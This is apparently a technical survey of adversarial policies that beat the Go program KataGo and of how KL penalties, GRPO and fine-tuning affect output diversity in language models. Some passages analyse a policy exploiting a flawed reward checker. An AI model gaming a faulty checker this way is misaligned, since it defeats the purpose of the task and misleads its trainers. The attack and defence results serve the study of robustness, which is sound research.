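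Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead. After the researchers blocked this strategy, a new adversary learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at 99% until just before the capture.

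This adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. Yet it lost to human amateurs, so it had found a particular weakness instead of learning to play Go well. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from its games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

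KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. After further training against this network, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks and other defences, training new adversaries against each one:

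| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Positions KataGo or its replacement examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same with newer attacks added, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A new program with a different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

Searching more positions reduces the risk. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary that beat the December 2023 network 65% of the time won only 27% when the program searched 65,536 positions. Defences also make attacks harder. But a tester who reused only the old adversary would have concluded that the program was safe, so a proper test has to train a new attack after each defence and report how much computing power both sides used.

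The new type of network was vulnerable too, which led Tseng and colleagues to suspect that the problem lies in self-play. A program that plays only against itself may rarely meet the positions where it makes its worst mistakes. They suggest training against a wider population of opponents, or with a method like DeepNash's. Making KataGo choose its moves more randomly would not teach it to recognize when a ring of stones is in danger.

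## Reading how much variety a training objective asks for

Pulling a policy towards a reference policy stabilizes self-play, and it is also a standard part of training language models with rewards. When no opponent adapts to the model, we can calculate the policy this training would reach if it worked perfectly, and how varied it would be.

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. We can therefore treat training as a one-step decision in which the question is the state and each whole answer is one of an enormous number of actions. If the objective is expected reward alone, some deterministic policy is optimal, as in any MDP, but adding a KL penalty changes the optimum.

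### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let R(y) be the reward for answer y, π(y) the model's probability of giving it, and ρ(y) the reference model's probability. The usual objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β × KL(π, ρ).

To find the best policy, multiply each answer's reference probability by e^(R(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = ρ(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z.

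To check that this is the optimum, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward, which gives R(y) = β ln π*(y) − β ln ρ(y) + β ln Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms with ρ cancel and leave

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same as moving the model towards π*.

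Z also cancels when we compare two answers:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ρ(y₁) / ρ(y₂)] × e^((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β).

Suppose two answers have equal reference probabilities and rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. The odds in favor of the better one are then e^(0.1/β) to 1:

| β | Odds | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 1.0005 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 1 |

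The last column is e raised to the power of the entropy, which is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 removes nearly all the variety, while the average reward rises only from 0.973 to almost 1.

Now suppose both answers earn a reward of 1, but the reference model is nine times as likely to produce the first as the second. The exponential factor is the same for both, so the odds stay 9 to 1 at every β.

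If two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which difference matters more. Suppose the first answer is nine times as likely as the second under the reference policy, but earns 0.9 while the second earns 1.0. The two are equally likely at the optimum when β = 0.1 / ln 9, or about 0.046. The first answer is more likely than the second when β is larger than this, and less likely when β is smaller.

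An entropy bonus can even out the odds between equally good answers. If its weight equals β, odds of 9 to 1 become their square root, 3 to 1. But the bonus also makes rare wrong answers, including nonsense, more likely.

### Do common settings favor a single answer?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues from these odds that common settings favor a concentrated policy even with perfect training. When rewards differ, a small β exaggerates the difference, and the paper describes 0.001 as a common choice. When rewards are equal, the optimal policy never raises the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one, however small β is.

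The reference odds between two long answers can be extreme. If one answer's tokens have a typical probability of 0.90 and the other's 0.85, after 200 tokens the first answer is about 92,000 times as likely as the second.

The argument about unequal rewards is strong, but the title is too sweeping when rewards are equal. Keeping the reference model's odds neither adds nor removes variety among the correct answers. If the reference model has fifty equally likely correct solutions, the optimum keeps all fifty.

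GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model to produce a random integer, 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. They tried a range of β values and random seeds. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favored.

The formula can't fully explain this result. At the optimum, the two numbers keep their original odds, so a run that stops producing one of them has overshot the optimum unless those odds were already extreme. A run that settles on 2 has reversed the odds, which can't happen at the optimum for any β when the rewards are equal. The training procedure must have caused at least that part of the collapse.

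Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. From each batch of sampled answers, the algorithm takes those with a reward above some threshold and picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z. Each good answer y then gets the reward

R(z) + β × [ln ρ(z) − ln ρ(y)].

ρ(y) now cancels in the formula for the optimum, so every good answer has the same probability as the anchor. In the 9-to-1 example, the rarer answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.22 when β = 0.1, but only to 1.0022 when β = 0.001.

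With MARA, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still followed the required format. Results on harder tasks were more mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a chat model and scored its answers with a second reward model not used in training. Two ordinary methods scored 1.28 and 1.32, while MARA scored 1.45 or 1.60, depending on which model came first in the KL penalty. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from about 3.9 to 4.1 and 4.6 with the two versions of MARA, but the standard errors were about 0.25, so the smaller gain could be chance. By one measure, the answers varied in meaning no more than those from ordinary training.

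In a search for drug molecules, MARA found more distinct high-scoring molecules in all four comparisons, and two of the differences were statistically significant. But the molecules didn't cover a wider range of structures, and in one comparison the number of structurally different groups fell from 67 to 59.

This pattern makes sense because MARA equalizes the probabilities of exact answers, not of the ideas behind them. At its optimum, a proof that the model can word in a thousand ways gets a thousand times the probability of a proof with only one wording. A trainer who wants varied methods has to define what counts as a different method.

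### Positive probability is not the same as variety

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, reach the opposite conclusion from the same formula. They train one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to detect them, with a KL penalty on both. If the reference model gives every action a positive probability, so does the optimum, because the exponential factor is never zero. They conclude that the first model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". (The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability.)

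The proof is correct, but positive probability is a very weak guarantee. At odds of 22,000 to 1, both answers have positive probability, but a user who draws 100 samples has less than a 0.5% chance of seeing the rarer one. Ordinary language models give every token positive probability even without a KL penalty, so both varied and collapsed models have full support. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward actions as the coefficient shrinks.

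A KL penalty can preserve variety if β is large enough relative to the differences in reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* likewise says that the penalty counteracts collapse but needs careful tuning. We should judge a particular setting by calculating the odds or the effective number of answers.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) warns that removing the KL penalty can cause collapse, because the model then has an incentive to put all its probability on the highest-reward response. That incentive exists when a single response is best, but with a verifiable reward of 1 or 0, all correct answers tie, so the reward gives the model no incentive to favor one correct answer over another.

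*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows how a small KL penalty breaks this tie. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to correct answers. You can sample from it by drawing answers from the reference model until one is correct. Of all policies that are always correct, the filtered model has the smallest divergence from the reference model.

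With these rewards, the penalty multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). If the reference model is correct 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9, and reaching 90% means multiplying them by 81, which requires a β of 0.23. If it is correct half the time, the odds only have to be multiplied by 9, so β can be 0.46. Because the same β leads to different accuracies for different reference models, Dymetman suggests choosing a target accuracy and calculating β from it.

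With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, which would raise the weaker model's accuracy from 10% to 99.96%. Even with perfect training, a much smaller β could add almost nothing on a question like this. Trainers may still need a much smaller β for questions that the reference model almost never gets right.

### When the model can't reach the optimum

The formula assumes the model can represent any distribution over answers. The filtered model weights the reference model's probability for each possible next token by the chance that the reference model would go on to produce a correct answer. A model may be unable to compute that chance, even if it can easily memorize one correct answer. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checkers, no standard language model can match the filtered model.

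He illustrates the consequences with five possible outputs, the first three of which are correct. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Restricting it to correct outputs doubles the first three probabilities, to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The table compares this filtered model with three other policies. The last two columns give J, the expected reward minus the penalty.

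| Policy | Probabilities of the three correct outputs | Total correct | KL from reference | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Filtered model with some errors | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33 | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Mostly the third output | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88 | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| Always the first output | 1, 0, 0 | 100% | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 |

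The filtered model scores highest at both values of β. If the model being trained can't represent it, the best of the other three depends on β. At 0.1, the best one keeps the reference model's variety and makes some errors. At 0.01, the best one always gives the same output, because the penalty is too weak to offset even a few percentage points of accuracy.

Dymetman then trained a model that couldn't represent the filtered version. It writes three tokens, each a 0, 1 or 2, and an answer is correct if the first and last tokens match. The model conditions only on the previous token, so it no longer has access to the first one when it writes the last. The reference model, which doesn't have this limit, is correct 35% of the time.

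As he reduced β, accuracy rose to nearly 100% and variety collapsed. With β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can write by copying the previous token. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model spreads its probability over all nine correct answers.

The combination of a small β and a limited model, which Dymetman presents as the cause, explains only the drop from nine answers to about three. This model is always correct only if it uses each middle token with a single first token, which limits it to at most three different answers. The drop from three to one doesn't raise the objective. A model that picks the first token at random and copies it twice is also always correct. If it picks in proportion to the reference probabilities of 000, 111 and 222, it diverges less from the reference than a model that always writes 000, so it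 scores higher at every β.

Training must have got stuck before it found a better policy. Dymetman reports a similar collapse in a model that could represent the filtered distribution. Starting from a solution trained with a moderate β greatly reduced that collapse, which supports this explanation.

It isn't clear how much this limitation matters for large language models. Unlike this small model, they can look back at everything they have written, but they may still be unable to predict which partial answers will turn out correct.

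### Other divergences and their costs

Putting the reference model first in the KL penalty, KL(ρ, π), produces a different optimum. Researchers call this the forward KL, and the usual KL(π, ρ) the reverse KL. They often describe the forward version as spreading probability widely and the reverse version as seeking a single peak. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this description can mislead when the divergence serves as a penalty. With a forward penalty, the optimal probabilities are

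β ρ(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers have equal rewards, their denominators are equal too, and they keep their reference odds just as they do under the usual penalty.

The order of the divergence matters more when rewards differ. For two answers with equal reference probabilities and rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the odds are:

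| β | Usual (reverse) penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

At small β, the forward penalty preserves much more variety than the usual penalty, but it also leaves more probability on wrong answers. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a correct answer, worth 1, or a wrong one, worth 0. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the forward penalty gives the wrong answer 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.005% under the usual penalty.

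Another approach is to train the model to match the filtered model directly. The reverse KL can't be used for this, because it is infinite if the model gives any probability to a wrong answer, which ordinary language models always do. The forward KL from the filtered model stays finite and penalizes the trained model for missing correct answers.

If the trained model can represent the filtered model exactly, it can match it without losing accuracy. Otherwise, accuracy can drop severely. For the three-token model, the policy that minimizes this forward KL is correct only 39% of the time, whereas the collapsed policy is correct almost every time. Dymetman also describes experiments by Kruszewski and colleagues with a family of divergences between the forward and reverse KL. Training with those closer to the forward KL preserved more variety but gave somewhat lower accuracy.

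*The Choice of Divergence* reports that penalties such as the forward KL raised both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k on mathematics problems and database queries. The method samples answers from the initial model and penalizes the trained model for becoming less likely to produce them, which the paper compares to rehearsal. These results don't contradict the calculation that equally rewarded answers keep the same odds under either penalty. Rehearsal may help because training otherwise stops short of the optimum or overshoots it.

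*Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that the reverse KL reinforces the first high-reward answer a model finds. Its method builds a target distribution over a group of sampled answers and approximately minimizes the forward KL to it. If the target is fixed and the model can represent it, matching the target minimizes both the forward and the reverse KL. In that case, the forward KL can help only by changing how the model reaches the target.

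Trainers can also specify the variety they want. *MaD-RL* (2026) rewards a model for matching a stated distribution, for example over the languages it uses when the prompt doesn't request one. For mathematics and programming, it combines this reward with one for correctness. It compares four ways of measuring the mismatch between the model's distribution and the target. One target gives some categories zero probability, which would make the reverse KL infinite, so for that measure the zeros are replaced with small positive numbers.

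*SAGE* keeps the usual penalty because a model without one may learn to exploit flaws in the reward. But it changes the reference model to encourage less common lines of reasoning where several seem plausible.

### Planning against an opponent who changes the reward

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) show in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* that maximizing reward with a KL penalty is mathematically equivalent to playing against an imaginary opponent who can alter the reward within limits. This equivalence makes precise how the penalty protects against a flawed reward.

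The opponent sees the policy's probabilities, but not which answer the model will draw, and subtracts an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each answer. A negative Δ(y) raises the reward. The changes must satisfy

Σ ρ(y) × e^(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

The most damaging change within this limit is

Δ(y) = β × ln(π(y) / ρ(y)).

In the worst case, the reward falls for answers that the policy gives more often than the reference model does, and rises for those it gives less often. The average reduction over the policy's answers is β × KL(π, ρ), which equals the penalty. J(π) is therefore the policy's worst-case expected reward, and the policy that maximizes J has the highest worst-case expected reward.

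In the earlier example, the two answers have equal reference probabilities and rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. The opponent's best reply cuts that answer's reward by 0.038 and raises the other's by 0.062, bringing both to 0.962. As in matching pennies, the player is then indifferent between the actions in the mix. A model that always gave the better answer would guarantee only 0.931, because the opponent could concentrate on that answer and cut its reward by 0.069.

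Two earlier papers argue for randomness with an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, show that an entropy bonus can produce the best policy for some problems where the goal is hidden. In repeated guessing without memory, for example, it can produce the square-root rule from the picture-labelling problem. They also connect the bonus to a game in which an opponent chooses the reward.

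Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that the reward plus the entropy bonus equals the worst case over a set of altered rewards. They also trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then placed an obstacle on the usual path. The policy trained without the bonus almost always hit the obstacle, while the policy trained with the bonus used many routes and often got past. They caution that a policy gains this robustness only with a fairly large entropy bonus.

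Brekelmans and colleagues correct one part of this interpretation. With an entropy bonus, the limit on the opponent becomes Σ e^(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1, without the reference probabilities. Leaving all the rewards unchanged would break this limit, since every term would equal 1. The opponent's best reply never lowers any reward, so the guarantee offers little protection against rewards that are too high. A KL penalty towards a uniform policy has the same optimum as the entropy bonus, but it allows the opponent to lower some rewards by raising others. A stronger KL penalty then gives more protection, as one would expect.

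The guarantee still doesn't cover a checker whose only fault is accepting some wrong answers, because the opponent has to balance cuts with increases. Uncertainty about the reward doesn't always require randomness. Like the doctor who can give only one treatment, a model with a single attempt should give the answer with the highest average reward, unless the designer wants protection against the worst case.

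Even when the formal guarantee doesn't apply, the formula for the optimum shows how often a policy would exploit a flaw in the reward. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are right, and another 1% are wrong but the checker accepts them. If both kinds get a reward of 1, the optimal policy keeps the 50-to-1 ratio between them, so with a small β only about 2% of its answers exploit the flaw. Without the penalty, a model that gave only these wrong answers would score as well as one that was always right.

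Now suppose the reward is graded and the flawed answers earn 0.1 more than the right ones. The right answers are still 18 times as likely as the flawed ones when β = 0.1, but the flawed answers become 440 times as likely as the right ones when β = 0.01.

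## Finding where training loses variety that the objective allows

When all correct answers earn the same reward, the reward can't explain why a model ends up repeating one of them. The cause may be the update rule, the random samples the model learned from, or an earlier stage of training that used no reward.

### Why equally good answers drift apart

A softmax policy gives each answer i a score zᵢ and a probability

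pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zₖ).

The sum cancels when we compare two answers, so their log-odds are just the difference in their scores: ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ.

Raising zᵢ a little adds probability to answer i at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and takes it from every other answer k at the rate pᵢpₖ. Expected reward therefore changes at the rate

pᵢrᵢ − pᵢ Σ pₖrₖ = pᵢaᵢ,

where aᵢ, the advantage, is the answer's reward minus the policy's current average reward. Plain gradient ascent changes each score at this rate, so the log-odds of i against j change at the rate

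pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Two equally good answers have the same advantage, but the more common one has the larger p, so its score rises faster.

The extra factor p comes from measuring the size of a step by how much the scores change. The natural gradient measures it by how much the probabilities change, using the KL divergence. If each score changes by a small amount xᵢ, expected reward rises by Σ pᵢaᵢxᵢ, and the KL divergence is about half the variance of x under the policy. Both quantities weight each answer by its probability, so the weights cancel and the best step makes xᵢ proportional to aᵢ. The log-odds then change at the rate

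aᵢ − aⱼ = rᵢ − rⱼ,

which is zero when the rewards are equal.

In the earlier example, correct answers A and B have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong answer has 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. Under the plain gradient, the gap between their logits widens at the rate 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04. Under the natural gradient, that gap stays the same, and training ends with A at 62.5% and B at 37.5%, the same 5-to-3 odds as at the start. Both rules maximize expected reward, so the objective alone can't explain why the plain gradient increasingly favors A.

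The comparison shows where the drift comes from but does not give trainers a ready-made fix. Computing an exact natural gradient for a large language model is impractical, and a real model's answers share parameters instead of having separate scores.

### Is collapse inevitable?

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu) derives how fast the log-odds between answers change under the plain gradient, and concludes that collapse is "inevitable" under expected return, whatever the optimization algorithm. The natural gradient is a counterexample. Under it, the log-odds between two answers change at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards, so answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. The paper's own abstract gives this natural-gradient rate.

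For the plain gradient, the claim is right about where training is heading but says little about how soon it gets there. The advantage of a correct answer equals the probability of a wrong one, so the drift slows as errors disappear. We can follow the example exactly by solving the equations for the average update:

| Probability of the wrong answer | A's share of the correct answers | Steps of size 1 |
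|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62.5% | 0 |
| 10% | 66% | 4 |
| 1% | 79% | 63 |
| 0.1% | 90% | about 570 |
| 0.01% | 97% | about 5,300 |

A's share approaches 100%, but each tenfold cut in errors takes about nine times as long as the one before. If training stops at 99% accuracy, the model still gives B about one time in five. Many trainers divide the advantages by their standard deviation. This speeds up the later steps, but the average update still takes the model through the same combinations of accuracy and A's share.

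A KL penalty changes where training ends up. Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds with KL regularization "as long as the objective remains expected return", but the penalty changes the objective by subtracting β ln(pᵢ/ρᵢ) from each answer's reward, where ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the reference model. Once pᵢ/ρᵢ is larger for A than for B, A's penalized reward is lower than B's, which works against the drift.

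If the reference model is the starting policy and β = 0.1, A's share peaks below 70% and then returns to 62.5%. With β = 0.001, it climbs to about 90% before the penalty outweighs the drift, then takes thousands of steps to return. A run that stops near the peak looks collapsed even though its objective favors the original odds. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) prove that equally good actions keep their starting proportions when a simple policy gradient method with a KL penalty converges.

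### Dividing rewards by probability

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by its current probability, which removes the factor p from the update. The score of answer i then changes at the rate rᵢ − pᵢR, where R is the sum of all answers' rewards. In the example, R is 2, so the log-odds of A against B fall at a rate of 0.4, and training ends with an even split.

This is a different objective, and it can lower the average reward. Training treats the probability in the divisor as a fixed number. If we differentiated it too, the gradient would vanish, because p × (r/p) equals r, which doesn't depend on p. With the divisor fixed, the update raises the sum of each answer's reward times the logarithm of its probability. That sum is highest when probabilities are proportional to rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards, this loses no reward. But if two answers earn 1 and 0.5, the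 policy ends up giving the worse one a third of the time, for an average reward of 0.83 instead of 1.

They tested the idea by modifying group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that samples several answers to each question and scores each by how far its reward lies above the group's average. The tasks came from HypoSpace, a benchmark that lists every valid answer to each problem. The researchers counted how many of those answers a trained 4-billion-parameter model found:

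| Task | GRPO | With rewards divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16% | 44% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical formulas that fit the data | 10% | 61% |

In a search for drug molecules that scored above 0.85 and had a known synthesis route, the change raised the number found from 418 to 1,580.

These are large gains, but they depend on the settings. The method estimates an answer's probability from its frequency in the group, so the group must be large enough for answers to repeat. On the causal task, groups of four recovered only 18% of the valid answers, barely more than GRPO. The 44% in the table came from the best of 15 combinations of group size and divisor limit. Two long proofs rarely match word for word, so using the method on mathematics would first require a way to group answers that share an idea.

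A grid experiment shows why the grouping matters. Two end points earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. An agent trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus learned to go to the first almost every time. Dividing by the frequency of each end point kept the agent going to both, though it still settled on a few paths to each.

### What small batches leave out

The drift described so far comes from the average update. Real training samples only a few answers per question, so which correct answers appear depends on chance.

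Suppose three correct answers, A, B and C, have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong answer has 0.2. A group of eight samples has no C in it 43% of the time. Suppose one such group contains four As, two Bs and two wrong answers. Its average reward is 0.75, so each correct sample has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. With a step size of 1, averaging over the group raises A's score by 0.125 and B's by 0.063, and lowers the wrong answer's by 0.188. C's score doesn't change, but its probability falls from 0.1 to 0.096 because the probabilities must add up to 1. C is correct, and it became less likely only because the group happened not to include it.

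C is now slightly less likely to appear in the next group. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* points out that an answer with a probability far below one over the group size almost never appears, so it gets no direct reinforcement and may not recover.

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, contrast this with perfect training. When all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimum under a KL penalty never lowers the probability of any of them. But they show that with a finite batch, every correct answer missing from the sample loses probability if the sampled correct answers were all more likely than the wrong ones. This condition is typical of questions the model already handles well.

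They also trained a small classifier on a fixed vector representing a Persian cat, and rewarded both "Cat" and "Persian" as labels. The classifier always settled on one of the two, depending on early sampling noise. Larger groups delayed this narrowing but didn't prevent it. Training on the Persian also made the classifier worse at labelling a Siamese, especially when the two had similar features. In a model with shared parameters, narrowing on one question can therefore spread to related ones.

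Dang and colleagues prove that sampling leads to collapse even when training starts with equal probabilities. With several equally good actions, one bad action, no KL penalty and small enough steps, both GRPO and the simplest policy gradient method end up choosing a single good action with probability 1. Their theorem applies to training that never stops and doesn't establish how long the collapse takes.

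Sampling noise may also explain why some runs of the number experiment in the previous section settled on 2 although the starting model favored 1. When rewards tie, the average drift can only strengthen the existing favorite, but a chance streak of samples can make another number the favorite.

### Reweighting the update

Several 2026 methods change how much each sampled answer counts in training. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* keeps the total weight of a group's correct answers the same but moves some of it from likely answers to unlikely ones. Fan and colleagues tried weighting answers by the reciprocal of their probability and found it unstable, because the probabilities of long answers vary enormously. They instead multiply the advantage of each correct answer by the number of wrong answers in its group. The multiplier is seven when seven answers are wrong but only one when a single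 answer is wrong, so questions the model usually answers correctly have less influence.

The table compares both methods with GRPO on mathematics problems. Results are averages over five benchmarks for the first method and six for the second. Each cell gives GRPO's result and then the new method's.

| Method | Model | Success on one attempt | Success within k attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* | DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | 41.8% → 39.7% | k = 64: 74.8% → 78.3% |
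| | DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 47.4% → 47.6% | k = 64: 79.7% → 83.3% |
| | Qwen2.5, 7B | 34.1% → 33.9% | k = 64: 68.4% → 73.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B | 62.7% → 64.4% | k = 8: 70.4% → 72.3% |
| | Qwen3, 8B | 64.2% → 65.6% | k = 8: 71.3% → 73.8% |
| | Qwen3, 14B | 69.7% → 71.2% | k = 8: 76.4% → 78.8% |

The first method gained 3 to 5 points over 64 attempts. On a single attempt, its score fell 2 points with the smallest model and changed little with the other two. The method also raised the share of equations that appeared in only one of a model's correct solutions from 0.18 to 0.22. An ordinary entropy bonus lowered that share to 0.15, perhaps because the bonus doesn't distinguish between variety in correct and wrong answers. The method's largest gain on a single benchmark over 64 attempts was 13 points, for Qwen2.5 on the 2024 AIME competition, which amounts to four problems out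 of 30.

Fan and colleagues report smaller gains that also appear on single attempts, so they reflect better accuracy as much as better variety. On the 8B model, another training method scored 65.60% on one attempt, against 65.63% for theirs. They report each method's best checkpoint, which inflates every score in their comparison.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, give unlikely correct answers a bonus and unlikely wrong answers an extra penalty, to make correct answers more varied without doing the same for errors. Compared with GRPO, their method raised pass@1 on mathematics by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points.

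They attribute diversity loss to two biases. Their "selection bias" is the sampling problem above, where correct answers with higher probability are more likely to be sampled and reinforced. Their "reinforcement bias" is that correct answers gain probability in proportion to what they already have. But that leaves the ratios between their probabilities unchanged, so by itself it doesn't narrow the mix of correct answers.

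Gai and colleagues also help explain why papers disagree about entropy bonuses. They counted the distinct correct solutions per problem in four tasks and measured how adding a bonus changed pass@8:

| Task | Average number of correct solutions | Effect of an entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves logic puzzles | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
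| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and there are often many ways to do it. When a task has only one or two solutions, extra randomness mostly adds errors. The results fit this explanation, but four tasks are too few to establish a rule.

### How much does reward training lose?

Beating GRPO on pass@k doesn't show that GRPO lowered it. For that we need a comparison with the model before reward training, which most of the results above leave out. Gai and colleagues provide one:

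| Attempts | GRPO minus starting model | Differential smoothing minus starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 2,048 | +0.7 | +4.0 |
| 3,072 | −1.4 | +2.7 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

GRPO kept its advantage until somewhere between 2,048 and 3,072 attempts. This agrees with *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which compared reward-trained models with their starting models at 1, 5 and 10 attempts and found no consistent collapse. When pass@k fell, pass@1 usually fell too. Reward training may therefore help a user who samples ten answers, but a search that samples thousands may do better with the original model.

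Pass@k can also miss diversity loss entirely. A model that writes the same correct proof every time has a pass@k of 100%. The score falls only when the answers lost in training include the correct one to a question the model now usually gets wrong.

### Variety lost before any reward

Before reward training, most language models go through supervised fine-tuning, where they learn to imitate example answers. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on mathematics solutions for ten passes through the data, without using any reward, and tested them along the way. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. On a set of school mathematics problems, the final answers, the sequences of arithmetic steps and the meanings of the solutions all became less varied.

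Fine-tuning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k by making success more uneven across questions. Suppose a model solves each of two questions half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@4 is 94%. If it later solves one question every time and the other 20% of the time, pass@1 rises to 60%, but pass@4 falls to 80%. Dang and colleagues saw this pattern in their data, where success rates moved towards 0 and 1. They suspect overfitting, in which a model becomes more confident than its accuracy justifies.

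Their remedy is to average the parameters of an early and a late checkpoint. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. Reward training also reached higher accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, restored variety but lowered accuracy. The loss of variety was smaller in a 7B model trained on broader data, where pass@k still rose, but more slowly.

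Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of output diversity through every stage of Olmo 3, a family of models with public checkpoints. They tested 13 models on 15 tasks, sampling 16 answers per prompt. They measured the variety of wording, the distance between meanings, logical disagreement between answers, and the effective number of different answers.

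The Think models learned from 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and then learned from a broader mix of sources. Both then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero models skipped straight to reinforcement learning. The table gives changes in the variety of meanings as percentages of the original model's level:

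| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the variety was lost before the reinforcement learning stage. In the Think models, that stage had no KL penalty and even restored a little variety. Karouzos and colleagues link the steep early loss to the use of only two teachers. That is plausible, but the Think and Instruct models also differed in their starting points and answer formats, so comparing them doesn't isolate the teachers' effect.

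Reinforcement learning may have preserved the RL-Zero models' variety because it changed their answers so little. On school mathematics, they got 50–61% of problems right, close to the original model's 56%, while the Think model got 93%. This makes the RL-Zero result weaker evidence that reward training is harmless. Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model sharply on particular tasks. On the same mathematics problems, the Instruct model's reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the original variety.

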